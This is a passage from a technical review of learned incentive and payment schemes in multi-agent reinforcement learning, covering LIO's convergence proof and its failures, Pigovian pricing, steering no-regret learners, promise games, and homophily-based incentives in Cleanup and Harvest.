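While the payments are still too small, agent 2 learns to defect, and its probability of cooperating falls to 0.2. The probability takes 11 updates to return to its starting value. An agent that started at 0.25 would reach zero on the fourth update. With exact gradients it would still recover, because the formula applies even at zero and the probability rises again once the gap passes 1.

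The gap also keeps growing after both agents always cooperate, so the proof guarantees cooperation but doesn't limit the size of the incentives the agents give each other.

### Where the conditions of the proof fail

In experiments, agents estimate gradients from the episodes they have played, and LIO's formula includes only the actions the recipient took. If agent 2 never cooperates during an episode, the incentive C doesn't appear in any reward, so its gradient is exactly zero. The penalty for giving incentives doesn't affect C either, because it covers only incentives that agent 1 gave. An agent whose probability of cooperating had reached zero would therefore stay there, although under the exact calculation it would recover.

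The problem begins well before the probability of cooperation reaches zero. At a probability of 0.2 per round, about 33% of five-round episodes contain no cooperation, and at 0.01 about 95% contain none. LIO's exploration floor protects against this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the final exploration rate is 1% and half of the random actions are cooperative, so even an agent that otherwise always defects would cooperate in about one episode out of 40.

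Sampling also adds noise. Suppose agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 cooperates half the time. From a single round, the basic policy-gradient estimate of agent 1's gain from more cooperation is −1/0.5 = −2 if agent 2 cooperated and 3/0.5 = 6 if it defected. The average is 2, which is correct, but half of the estimates have the wrong sign. Averaging over many rounds reduces the noise but takes more data. Subtracting an expected return also reduces it, but that return has to be learned.

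Another difficulty is that the proof assumes agents adjust their probabilities directly. Practical policies usually adjust numbers that a function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1, and near the ends of that range a given step changes the probability very little. With the standard sigmoid function, a factor p(1 − p) enters the giver's gradient twice, once through the recipient's step and once through its effect on the giver. The gradient is therefore about 640 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. So when cooperation becomes rare, the gap grows more slowly, even though a larger gap is needed. This needn't prevent cooperation, since Baumann and colleagues used sigmoid policies with exact values, and their planner still produced cooperation in all three of their matrix games.

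A table with two entries also differs from a neural network in that its incentive for an act doesn't change if nobody performs that act. In a network, the same weights determine many incentives, so training on common acts can change the incentives for rare ones. This probably explains the incentives that the harvester gives for missed shots in Cleanup.

The proof also leaves out the charge to agent 1 for paying agent 2. In the example above, raising C by one unit raises agent 2's probability of cooperating by 0.1, which is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to agent 1. If agent 1 is charged 1 per unit paid, the same increase adds an expected charge of 0.5, because agent 2 initially cooperates with probability 0.5. Agent 1 therefore lowers the payment, even though a more cooperative partner might benefit it for hundreds of rounds. LIO counts the full charge but only the benefit from one learning step, which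 helps explain why the weight on the charge needs such careful tuning.

Agent 1 must also know how agent 2 learns. This knowledge matters less in the reference game, where any learner that shifts toward the action with the higher reward moves in the predicted direction. In larger games, the size of each learning step also matters.

Finally, the proof depends on agent 1 always gaining 2 from agent 2's cooperation. In the three-player Escape Room, an agent heading for the door gains 11 when another agent pulls the lever (10 instead of −1), but only if the third agent pulls it too. If the third agent pulls 5% of the time, the expected gain is 0.55, and if it never pulls, the gain is zero. A giver can't learn to reward one cooperator until the other sometimes cooperates. Each giver also considers only its own gain, so it may leave other agents to give the rewards.

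Yang and colleagues say that LIO is difficult to analyse in general Markov games because policies and incentive functions learn from different episodes, while every agent's updates affect the others. This difficulty does not mean that LIO must fail in such games, but the evidence that it works in larger games comes from experiments rather than the proof.

### Setting payments equal to the harm done to others

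Convergence is easier to prove if the designer specifies what a payment should equal. A Pigovian tax or subsidy equals the size of the externality, which is the effect of one player's action on everyone else. In the reference game, defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 2, so the Pigovian tax on defecting is 2.

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, developed a planner that tracks externalities while the players are still learning. Each player i chooses a number xᵢ, such as an amount of energy to use, and bears a cost ℓᵢ. The planner charges pᵢ per unit, or pays a subsidy if pᵢ is negative. The externality is

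eᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ

where Φ is the social cost, so eᵢ is the part of the cost of one more unit that player i ignores. The planner moves its price a fraction β of the way toward that value:

new pᵢ = (1 − β) pᵢ + β eᵢ

If the price stops changing, it equals the externality. The player's cost for one more unit, including the charge, then equals that unit's full social cost, so a player who minimises its own cost makes the socially best choice. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such resting point and that it is the social optimum. They assume that every set of prices leads to a single equilibrium that responds smoothly to price changes, that players choose from a bounded range, and that the social cost is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped).

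Maheshwari and colleagues need further conditions to guarantee that the process reaches this point. The players' learning must converge whenever prices stay fixed, prices and strategies must stay bounded, and the planner's steps must become negligible compared with the players'. The price adjustment must also be stable. They verify these conditions for traffic routing if the tolls start close enough to the best ones, and for a class of network games from any starting point.

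They also give an example in which gradient-based planning fails. Drivers making up one unit of traffic choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals the amount of traffic on it. An even split gives the lowest total travel time, 0.5, while putting everyone on one road gives the highest, 1. Suppose the tolls are 0 and 2. Everyone takes the free road because its travel time plus toll is at most 1, while the other road's is at least 2. A small change in either toll doesn't change anyone's choice, so the gradient is zero and the planner stays at the worst outcome.

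The externality rule avoids this problem. On each road the externality equals the traffic, so the toll on the full road rises toward 1 while the toll on the empty road falls toward 0. If β = 0.1 and drivers reach equilibrium between updates, then after four updates the toll is 0.34 on the full road and 1.31 on the empty one. This gap is small enough for some drivers to switch roads, and both tolls eventually settle at 0.5. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, draws the same contrast with gradient-based planning.

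The theorem doesn't formally cover the reference game, because total reward there is linear in the two players' probabilities of cooperating and so isn't strictly convex. The rule still works there because the externality is 2 whatever the players do. Starting from zero with β = 0.1, the charge for defecting passes 1 on the seventh update and then approaches 2, whereas LIO's idealised payments grow without limit.

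This planner is reliable because it has information that LIO's givers lack. It has to know how a small change in each player's action affects that player's cost and the social cost, but not how the players learn. In Cleanup, the externality of clearing waste is the value of apples that grow later and that someone else may pick. A planner would have to estimate this value from experience, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that payments add nothing to the social cost, and Maheshwari and colleagues leave open the case in which they do.

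### Learning payments by gradient with many players

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, prove convergence for a method closer to LIO. The designer chooses an objective and any smooth family of incentives with adjustable parameters, then updates those parameters once after each small learning step by the players. Each update uses a formula for how the players' equilibrium would shift if the incentives changed, with their current strategies used in place of the equilibrium. The resulting estimate is wrong at first but improves as the players approach equilibrium.

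The theorem requires every allowed incentive to produce a unique, strongly stable equilibrium, one that the players' learning always pulls them toward. The designer's objective, measured at equilibrium, must be strongly convex in the incentives, and any noise in the players' feedback must be unbiased and bounded. When players choose from an unlimited continuous range, the bound on the squared error in the incentives shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/3), where k is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps. When they choose among a finite set of actions, the rate is k^(−2/7), and the same reduction takes about 3,200 times as many steps.

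When players had a finite set of choices, Liu and colleagues had to mix a small, gradually decreasing amount of uniformly random play into every strategy. They tested this on the Sioux Falls road network, where the designer could charge tolls on 20 selected roads. Without the mixing, the probability of some choices reached zero too early and the algorithm failed after a few iterations. LIO's exploration floor plays a similar role.

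The theorem concerns learning the best incentives in the family the designer chose, not whether that family includes a good scheme. In the Sioux Falls test, if the road that most needs a toll isn't one of the 20 that can be tolled, even perfect learning won't reach the socially best traffic pattern.

Neither the two-road example nor the reference game satisfies the convexity condition. At equilibrium in the reference game, everyone defects when the gap between payments is below 1 and cooperates when it is above 1. Total reward is constant on each side of 1, so a designer that uses only equilibrium outcomes has no gradient to follow. LIO avoids this problem because it uses the recipient's next learning update. When the gap is below 1, a slightly larger payment slightly reduces the recipient's move toward defection, and the giver can measure that change.

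For games without a unique stable equilibrium, Liu and colleagues suggest assuming that players choose somewhat randomly. In the reference game, players with a moderate amount of randomness (0.5 in the standard model) would cooperate 12% of the time with no gap, 50% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. This gives the designer a gradient to follow, although the curve is S-shaped and still doesn't meet the convexity condition. Liu and colleagues note that the method can still converge to a local optimum without convexity, but that optimum may be poor.

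### Steering players toward an equilibrium that already exists

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes much less about how the players learn. It requires only that players have no regret in the long run, meaning each player's average reward eventually matches what its best fixed strategy would have earned. A mediator who knows the game picks one of its equilibria as a target and may pay players but not fine them.

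The payment rule is a fixed formula. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player who takes its target action gets a small bonus α, plus 1 if someone else has deviated from the target. In a Stag Hunt with R = 1, T = 0.75, P = 0.25 and S = 0, a cooperator gets 1 + α whether the other player cooperates or defects. Defecting earns at most 0.75, so cooperation is always better. Once everyone cooperates, the mediator pays each player only α, which it can set lower for a longer series of rounds.

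For one-shot games that players repeat T times, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average payment and the distance from the target are both at most 2√ε, where ε = 4n R(T)/T. Here n is the number of players and R(T) is their maximum total regret. For two players whose regret grows like √T, the bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million.

The target must already be an equilibrium, which excludes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the reference game, a player facing a cooperator gains 1 by defecting, so a mediator that can only reward would have to pay both players at least 1 per round to sustain mutual cooperation. Fines would avoid most of that cost, so the ban on negative payments, which also applies in LIO, matters more when payments cost something.

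Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer players in every game. Players can stay at a bad equilibrium, leave it only when the mediator's payments make leaving attractive, and go back once the budget runs out. They can do this while keeping their regret low.

Steering can also be impossible in games with several moves, if the mediator sees only what actually happened and not what players would have done in other situations. Any constant cap on payments per round is then too low in some games, even when players have no regret at all. In an n-player Stag Hunt, for example, the mediator can safely reward a lone cooperator only in a situation that arises rarely, so the payment there must exceed n/2 to outweigh a frequent reward of 1/2 for defecting. Steering becomes possible again if the cap grows in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds.

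Both restrictions apply to LIO in Cleanup, which observes only actual play and has a fixed cap of 2. The theorem shows that a sensible-looking cap can rule out every workable scheme in some games. It doesn't show that LIO must fail in Cleanup, because it concerns specially constructed games and allows the players to follow any no-regret behaviour. The convergence theorems, by contrast, show that certain structure is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

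### When players can promise anything

A planner that serves the group will offer a good scheme if it can find one, but players with their own interests may not want to. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) studies players who can make binding promises before a game, such as "if you cooperate, I will pay you 2". A promise may depend on anyone's actions, including the promiser's own, and any payment comes out of the promiser's payoff. All players know all the payoffs, and making promises is free.

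One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = −1, T = 4 and P = 0. If each player promises the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and both get 2. But the first player can do better by promising the second slightly more than 1 whenever either of them cooperates. Paying for its own cooperation offsets part of the 2 it would receive for cooperating, so the first player now prefers to defect, while the second still prefers to cooperate. The first player ends up with almost 3 and the second with slightly more than 0, for a total of 3 instead of 4.

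Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test for two players. A player's solo payoff is what it could secure if it alone were allowed to make promises. Promises can support an outcome only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. In the example, a player can defect and still get the other to cooperate by paying it just over 1, which leaves the defector with almost 3. The best total is 4, so the players can't both get that much, and no settled set of promises supports mutual cooperation.

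With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the solo payoff is also 3, but now mutual cooperation gives both players that much, so promises can support it. In any symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the relevant solo payoff is T − (P − S), the reward for defecting on a cooperator minus the payment needed to persuade that player to cooperate. This is no higher than R exactly when greed (T − R) is no higher than fear (P − S). In the reference game both equal 1, so mutual cooperation just meets this condition.

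Under the idealised conditions of Yang and colleagues' proof, LIO agents would cooperate even in the example that fails this test. Each agent still benefits when the other cooperates, so the gap in payments keeps growing. The agents lose nothing by paying, and a giver's payment can't depend on its own action, so it can't cancel part of what the other agent offers. Jackson and Wilkie point out that earlier studies of public goods found efficient outcomes partly because players could reward only other people's contributions. Restricting what players can promise helps the group in these games.

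The results are more favourable with three or more players. Jackson and Wilkie prove that promises can then support any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. A player can commit itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it defects. With two players, the other can cancel this commitment by promising to return M, but with three, a player who wants to cancel it must return 2M after receiving only M. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third who takes no action and only holds deposits. The advantage may disappear if all the other players coordinate to undo one player's promises.

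The timing of promises may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that letting players respond to each other's promises changes little, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that some kinds of efficient outcome survive more often when two players take turns making offers. Both analyses establish which promises are stable among players who already understand the game, but neither shows that learning agents would find the right ones.

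Restrictions on who may promise what can also do harm. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which two agents act and two principals care about the result. The efficient outcome is an equilibrium if all four can promise payments to one another. Prat and Rustichini studied such games but allowed payments only from principals to agents, and the efficient outcome was no longer an equilibrium.

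## Robustness tests of the best-known method

Guresti and colleagues tested LIO's robustness beyond the two-move game that its proof covers. In Cleanup, they varied the built-in structure of the incentive function, the agents' starting positions, and whether the function keeps learning. LIO was sensitive to these settings. They also found that it didn't reliably produce incentives for a system in which the incentives no longer change. Their abstract gives the direction of these findings but not their size, so we can't tell from it how much a particular constraint improves reliability.

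Although the paper was published in 2025, a conference had accepted it by 2022, according to Güresti's *Curriculum Vitae*. Vanlıoğlu (2022) also examined LIO's robustness in the same game, in *Analysis of meta-gradient incentive algorithm for cooperative behavior in social dilemma problems*. The findings therefore concern the original method, not its later competitors.

### Inputs and starting positions

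The test of built-in structure most directly addresses whether incentive functions can be learned without it. In Cleanup, the obvious candidate for such structure is the vector that marks which agents fired the cleaning beam. Without this vector, the function would have to learn which of the six actions can help the group.

Learning which actions to reward is hard because a cleaning shot benefits the giver only later, when apples grow and the giver picks them. LIO's gradient spreads credit for that benefit over all the recipient's actions in a 50-step episode, and much of the result is noise. This noise can lead the incentive function to reward a step to the left but not a step to the right if its input is the full action, but not if its input is the vector, which is the same for both steps.

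Starting positions matter because two identical agents have to settle on different roles. If one agent always starts nearer the river, it is consistently better placed to clean, and a division of labour can form around that. Randomising the starting positions removes this consistent advantage. Guresti and colleagues combined this test with an option to give the agents unequal power to reward each other, which could also help them settle into separate roles.

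An independent comparison also found LIO fragile. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* used LIO as a baseline in four games, with five runs each, and it performed poorly in all of them. One was a four-agent version of Cleanup in which agents clean by walking onto the waste instead of firing a beam, so a designer has no separate cleaning action to single out as an input. But the number of agents and the map also changed, so the poor result can't be attributed to the missing input.

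Poor tuning may have contributed to LIO's weak results, judging by another of the four games. Clearing a snowdrift gives every agent a reward of 6 and takes 4 from the agent that does it, which still gains 2. An agent's only reason not to clear one is that another agent might do it instead, yet LIO struggled here too. The paper presents a competing method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. It also points out that a designer has to set LIO's payment scale by hand for each game, which is itself a weakness.

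### The charge for paying

If the penalty for giving incentives is too large, agents stop giving them, and without a penalty they may give pointless ones. Yang and colleagues found that penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, but the reference game shows why no single weight is safe.

The earlier calculation for a weight of 1 extends to any weight α. If agent 2 cooperates with probability p, and an extra unit of payment raises p by a, agent 1 raises its payment for cooperating only while

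αp < 2a

With a = 0.1 and p = 0.5, any weight above 0.4 makes the payment shrink. If the recipient learns ten times more slowly, the limit falls to 0.04. The right weight depends on how fast the recipient learns, which an agent dealing with strangers wouldn't know.

A weight that works early in training can also be too large later, because p changes. With a weight of 0.3, no payment for defecting, and the step sizes from the earlier worked example, agent 1 raises the payment while agent 2 cooperates less than two-thirds of the time and lowers it once agent 2 cooperates more. Under the idealised update formulas, the payment keeps cycling between about 0.55 and 1.55, and agent 2's probability of cooperating cycles between 26% and 100%. Each cycle takes roughly 53 updates, and for nearly half of it the payment is below 1, which is too small to make cooperation worthwhile.

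Yang and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight during training. They also propose a mechanism, either hand-designed or learned, to keep the charge from eliminating payments before their effect can be measured. The hand-designed version would add more built-in structure.

### Lapses during training

Cooperation in LIO's own Cleanup runs was less steady than one would expect from the final scores. Near episode 30,000 on the small map, an agent that had consistently been cleaning stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues explain that all agents keep exploring, so an agent may change its behaviour if it receives incentives for the wrong actions. Yet at the 30,000-episode checkpoint, the harvester still gave a scripted partner a much larger incentive for hitting waste than for missing it. An incentive function can therefore reward the right actions in a scripted test and still fail to keep its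 real partner cleaning.

By episode 40,000, when the harvester was also rewarding missed shots, exploration produced few new examples of misses. At the final exploration rate of 5%, with six actions to choose from, only about one in three 50-step episodes contains a random shot, and some of those shots hit.

This forgetting happened with the cleaning-beam vector in place. The built-in structure preserved the distinction the designers had encoded, between firing and not firing, but not the distinction between a hit and a miss, which had to be learned.

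The less successful one-episode variant of LIO has a related problem. It estimates how the updated recipient would behave by reweighting the old episode, giving more weight to actions that the new policy makes more likely. Reweighting can't provide evidence about actions the recipient never took. The full method's new episode adds evidence, but only about the recipient's current behaviour.

### Why frozen incentives can fail

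A frozen incentive function can't be corrected, so it must already give the right incentives in situations that arose only early in training. Guresti and colleagues sent the agents back into such situations by resetting exploration. In Cleanup, an agent that starts exploring again wanders around the river and misses shots, and LIO's harvester had stopped giving the right incentives in those cases.

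Freezing the function can expose two faults. The first is that payments may have become too small. In the example with a charge of 0.3, a designer who freezes the function at a random point in the cycle has nearly an even chance of fixing the payment below 1. A new recipient would then learn to defect and keep defecting, because the payment could no longer rise. Without the charge, the payment keeps growing, so any late enough freeze would work. The charge limits waste, but it can therefore make a frozen function less reliable.

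The second fault is that a neural network gives an output for every input, even when it has had no relevant training data. The clearest experiments on this are from single-agent learning. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward functions on comparisons between pieces of behaviour. One agent, the sampler, learned from the reward function and supplied the behaviour for further comparisons. They then froze the function and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

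In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long they trained the sampler, the agent whose behaviour is compared, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They learned ten reward functions for each setting and trained five new agents on each function. With more training, the samplers did better but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contain too little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new agent has to do.

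A simpler task made the faulty rewards directly visible. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The sampler, the agent trained alongside the reward function, rarely visited the other room, and the network sometimes assigned high rewards there that had no basis in the data. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained networks prevented the failure, since their errors in unvisited places tended to cancel out. The sampler's own performance barely changed, so testing the reward function only on the sampler would not have revealed the improvement.

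The same mechanism probably applies to LIO, whose harvester also learns from a partner that steadily improves. The analogy is incomplete because LIO learns payments from their effect on the giver's return, not from comparisons. McKinney and colleagues found that training the sampler for longer had no significant effect in their small tabular tasks, so the problem doesn't appear everywhere.

Frozen functions do not always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with an existing reward function and corrects it using feedback. Newly initialised policies trained on the corrected functions reached near-optimal performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. The existing function may help by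 giving reasonable values where feedback is missing. If so, built-in structure is making up for missing data.

Another remedy is to reset the recipients periodically so that training keeps including inexperienced ones. In *IQ-Flow*, Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2023) trained a central planner in Cleanup and saw performance drop late in training, when the agents' policies became "too disconnected from the mechanism". They then reset the agents every 1,000 episodes. Once frozen, the planner trained new agents well.

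### When recipients can refuse

Because LIO's recipients can't refuse payments, they are open to a form of exploitation in which a giver pays for cooperation until it becomes a habit and then stops paying. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measures this as

exploitation = max(0, return as an independent learner − return under LIO)

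where the second return includes payments. The thesis uses a two-player Escape Room in which the open door is worth 1.1 instead of 10. Independent learners stay at the start and get 0. With LIO, one agent took the reward at the door while the other kept going to the lever after its payments had faded, and finished below 0. In the original game, independent learners rush to the closed door and lose 1 each, so the agent at the lever does no worse under LIO and the measure shows no exploitation.

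Chelărescu then added an action that rejects incoming payments, though the giver still bears their cost. This ended exploitation but also cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start. The game is a severe test, however, because pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1 and the door gives a reward of 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off than doing nothing. In the original game, any payment between 1 and 10 would. The thesis therefore shows that refusal can destroy cooperation when there is little to share, but not whether it does so when there is much more.

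In Cleanup, the agent that gave rewards lost out. Chelărescu reports a return of about −60 for this agent, which picked apples, and about +100 for the one that cleaned, while independent learners got about 5 each. These figures are consistent with the giver handing over the maximum reward at every step. The maximum is 2 and an episode has 50 steps, so the recipient would get exactly 100, and a giver with 40 apples would finish at −60. Chelărescu kept LIO's default settings, under which the penalty for giving has a weight of 0.0001, so giving away 100 counted as a loss of only 0.01 for the incentive function. When the giver tried to give less, the other agent stopped cooperating.

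*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* leaves the effect of refusal open, but *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that refusal need not be harmful. In its experiment, LIO ran in Escape Room with one agent that ignored all incentives but still gave them to others. The group reached cooperation sooner, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 with two players, and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 with four. The agent that ignored incentives took the maximum reward and had no reason to pull the lever, which probably helped the others settle into their roles. In Chelărescu's game, the agent needed at the lever could also refuse.

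Accepting every payment is risky too. Nikkhoo and colleagues also had one agent send the others a constant payment much larger than any other reward, and the group's success rate fell sharply. A payment that is the same for every action gives no information about which action to take, and a large one obscures the payments that do. LIO's cap on payments does not prevent this, because the cap is part of the giver's network and a manipulative giver can leave it out. A limit that recipients apply to incoming payments would still work.

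### How far the results extend

The results of Guresti and colleagues show that an incentive function isn't necessarily good just because the agents trained with it cooperate. They don't show that every learned function needs built-in structure, because LIO looks only one learning step ahead and trains against its partners' current behavior, and another method could change both.

The failures are more worrying in one respect because the game is small. With two agents and the whole map in view, a giver in Cleanup has far fewer situations to learn than it would in a larger game. But a small group also depends more on each agent. When the only cleaner stops cleaning, apple production stops, whereas a larger group may have a replacement. In a four-player Escape Room that needed two agents at the lever, Nikkhoo and colleagues found that the group still often succeeded when one agent refused to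 take part. Results also differ between games of similar size. When Altmann and colleagues changed the scale of rewards during training, LIO held up in four-player Coin but deteriorated elsewhere.

Most of these tests also keep conditions that favour the method. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) notes that research on incentives mostly uses agents with identical or very similar policies. A frozen function that fails with a reset copy of its old partner would probably do no better with a different kind of learner. LIO's agents can also give incentives without losing any of their own reward. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoners Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (2022) treats the set-up as having shortcomings, requires agents to give up reward to provide incentives, and derives sufficient conditions for stable cooperation or its absence.

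The hardest question is whether the failures call for more built-in structure or for better training data. The sensitivity to inductive bias suggests structure. The failures of frozen incentive functions suggest data at least as much, since resetting the agents helped IQ-Flow and the cleaning-beam vector didn't stop LIO from losing what it had learned about missed shots. Either remedy can also substitute for the other, because a designer can build the value of a missed shot into the function or make sure that the training data keeps including missed shots. An experiment to measure what structure adds has to vary the constraint while holding the agents' experience as constant as possible. LIO's robustness tests changed both when they removed an input or moved the starting positions.

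## Experiments that constrain who rewards whom

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained agents with and without one extra term in the training objective and kept the rest of the method the same. They wanted to fix a problem they had seen when agents learn freely to reward or punish each other. Cooperation kept rising and collapsing, so the final score depended on when training stopped.

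The proposed explanation is the second-order social dilemma. Only the agent that rewards or punishes others gives up payoff to do so, but the whole group gains from the better behaviour that follows. Each agent therefore does best by leaving the rewarding and punishing to others.

### A public good with ten agents

Dong and colleagues use a one-step game for ten agents to explain the problem. A contributor gives up 1 to add 3 to a common pot, which all participants split equally. A defector contributes nothing and still takes a share. An agent can also stay out and receive a fixed reward of 1. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute, 0 if all defect and 1 if all stay out.

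With ten participants, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of the 3 it adds to the pot, so it would gain 0.7 by defecting. With two, it gets back 1.5, which is more than the 1 it put in. This produces a cycle. When most agents contribute, they learn to defect, and the pot shrinks until a share is worth less than 1. Agents then drop out, and contributing becomes worthwhile again in the small group that remains. When Dong and colleagues trained simple policy-gradient agents on the game, cooperation oscillated in all three runs, and the population kept circling near the point where everyone stays out.

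### Why punishers lose out

The next version adds punishers, which contribute and also fine defectors. The equations divide both the fine, p = 2, and its cost to the punisher, k = 0.35, by the number of agents, n = 10. Each defector therefore loses 0.2 per punisher, and each punisher loses 0.035 per defector.

Write θⱼ,D for the probability that agent j defects. Agent i can compare the gradient for punishing with the gradient for contributing without punishing:

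gradient for punishing − gradient for contributing = −(k/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ,D

Contributors who punish and contributors who don't otherwise earn the same, because both contribute to the pot and both benefit when fines deter defectors. If the nine others each defect half the time, punishers earn 0.035 × 4.5, or about 0.16, less than non-punishers. They never earn more, so learning always favours contributors who leave the punishing to others.

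Dong and colleagues then worked out where the population ends up from every possible starting mix of the four strategies. They call the mixes that lead to lasting cooperation the safe region. With these punishers the safe region was empty, and it stayed empty when they changed each of the main parameters in turn by 20%.

The formula doesn't fully explain an empty region, because the punishers' disadvantage is zero when nobody defects. If all ten agents take part and each punishes more than 39% of the time, the expected fines exceed the 0.7 that a defector saves. If every agent starts by punishing 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between contributing and defecting, defection soon disappears under the published gradients, and punishers are then at no disadvantage.

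So something has to keep producing defectors, and in learning agents that is exploration. If random exploration makes each agent defect 5% of the time, punishing yields about 0.016 less per round than contributing. Nothing offsets this small disadvantage, so punishing declines until it falls below 39%. Defecting then becomes advantageous, and cooperation collapses quickly. A slow decline followed by a sudden collapse would fit the oscillations.

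One possible fix is for punishers to also fine contributors who don't punish. If everyone takes part, punishing then does better than only contributing once punishers make up about 15% of the population. This creates a safe region, although only one of three training runs ended in it. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that such rules, called metanorms, lead to an endless regress. Someone has to punish the agents who don't punish, and those who decline to do so become third-order free riders, and so on. The ten-agent game avoids this regress only because its punishers can't fine defectors without also fining contributors who don't punish.

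### Givers that look one step ahead

The gradient above describes agents that take everyone else's behaviour as given. A LIO giver also counts the effect of its incentives on the recipient's next update, which could make punishing worthwhile. Dong and colleagues analyse this case in an appendix, for a game without the option to stay out, and find that the sign of the gradient depends on the learning rate β. With the numbers from the example, and nobody punishing yet, it works out as

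gradient for punishing = −0.035 × (expected number of defectors among the others) + 0.32β

If the nine others each defect half the time, an agent gains by starting to punish only if β is above 0.49. If they each defect 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.10. A β of 0.49 is very large, since it means that an advantage of 1 for contributing raises the probability of contributing by 49 percentage points in a single update. With ordinary learning rates, an agent that looks one step ahead rarely expects to gain more than it loses by being the first to punish.

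The diagnosis is less convincing for LIO's own Cleanup experiments, where the penalty for giving rewards was so small that agents had almost nothing to gain by leaving others to give them. If cooperation under LIO oscillates even with such a small penalty, the cause may be one of the training failures described earlier, such as incentive functions losing what they had learned about which actions to reward.

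### Homophily

In sociology, homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Dong and colleagues turn it into a rule for learning, under which agents that act alike should also give incentives alike. In the ten-agent game, contributors and punishers act alike because both pay into the pot. The rule therefore converts the less common of the two into the more common with probability λ = 0.2. The comparison between punishing and contributing becomes

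−(k/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ,D + 2λ × s × min(θᵢ,C, θᵢ,P)

where θᵢ,C and θᵢ,P are agent i's own probabilities of contributing and punishing. The factor s is +1 if the other agents punish more often than they merely contribute, and −1 if they do so less often.

The rule strengthens whichever habit is already more common. If every agent punishes 60% of the time, contributes 30% and defects 10%, the first term is about −0.03 and the second is +0.12, so punishing now has the advantage. If agents instead contribute 60% of the time and punish 30%, the second term becomes −0.12 and punishers disappear faster than they would without homophily.

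With homophily, the safe region returns and is larger than the one created by fining non-punishers. The region grows with λ but levels off at about 40% of all starting mixes. From some of the remaining mixes, the population can still cycle forever without reaching cooperation.

### Homophily in Cleanup and Harvest

In a game with many steps, the agents have no "contributor" or "punisher" labels, so the method has to estimate their similarity from behaviour. At each step, an agent chooses an ordinary action, sees what the others did, and then rewards, fines or ignores each of them. A reward or fine changes the recipient's reward by ten times the amount it subtracts from the giver's.

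Each agent learns two Q-functions, one for ordinary actions and one for incentives, which estimate the return from each available choice. The action Q-function trains on the agent's extrinsic reward plus the incentives it receives. The incentive Q-function trains on extrinsic reward minus what the agent loses by giving incentives, and excludes incentives received. It also discounts the future less, so a reward 50 steps away keeps 78% of its value, compared with 8% in the action Q-function.

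With ten agents, a giver has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible combinations of incentives at each step. The method adds up separate estimates for the nine recipients instead of estimating every combination.

The homophily term is a loss, which training tries to make small:

L = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ (1 if i and j act alike, otherwise 0) × (similarity of their incentives)

A clustering algorithm identifies which agents act alike by sorting them into two to four groups based on what they did in the last ten steps, such as how much they harvested and how much waste they cleaned. The method measures how similar two agents' incentives are by comparing what they give each third agent. An apple picker therefore learns to give cleaners incentives similar to those the other apple pickers give them. The term that encourages this similarity has a weight of only 0.01 in the full training objective.

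Dong and colleagues tested the method in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten, using five seeds. It produced stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. LIO agents, run with the LIO designers' code, cooperated within 2 million steps in three-agent Cleanup but did worse in larger groups. Agents with a built-in aversion to unequal rewards oscillated in five-agent Cleanup and never learned to cooperate in Harvest. Another baseline, which rewards agents for influencing what others do, typically needs about 100 million steps.

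In recordings of five-agent Cleanup, between about 2 and 3.3 million training steps, one agent rewarded the cleaners while others collected apples and gave nothing, and the group's return oscillated. Over the next 600,000 steps, the apple pickers began to jointly reward cleaners and penalize agents that stood by the waste without cleaning. By the end, three agents picked apples and rewarded the two that cleaned.

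Removing the homophily term is the most informative test, because everything else stays the same. Without the term, returns dropped sharply, especially in larger groups, and the method did worse than every baseline in Cleanup with five or ten agents. In the three-agent game, the incentives that cleaners received fluctuated without the term but were steady with it.

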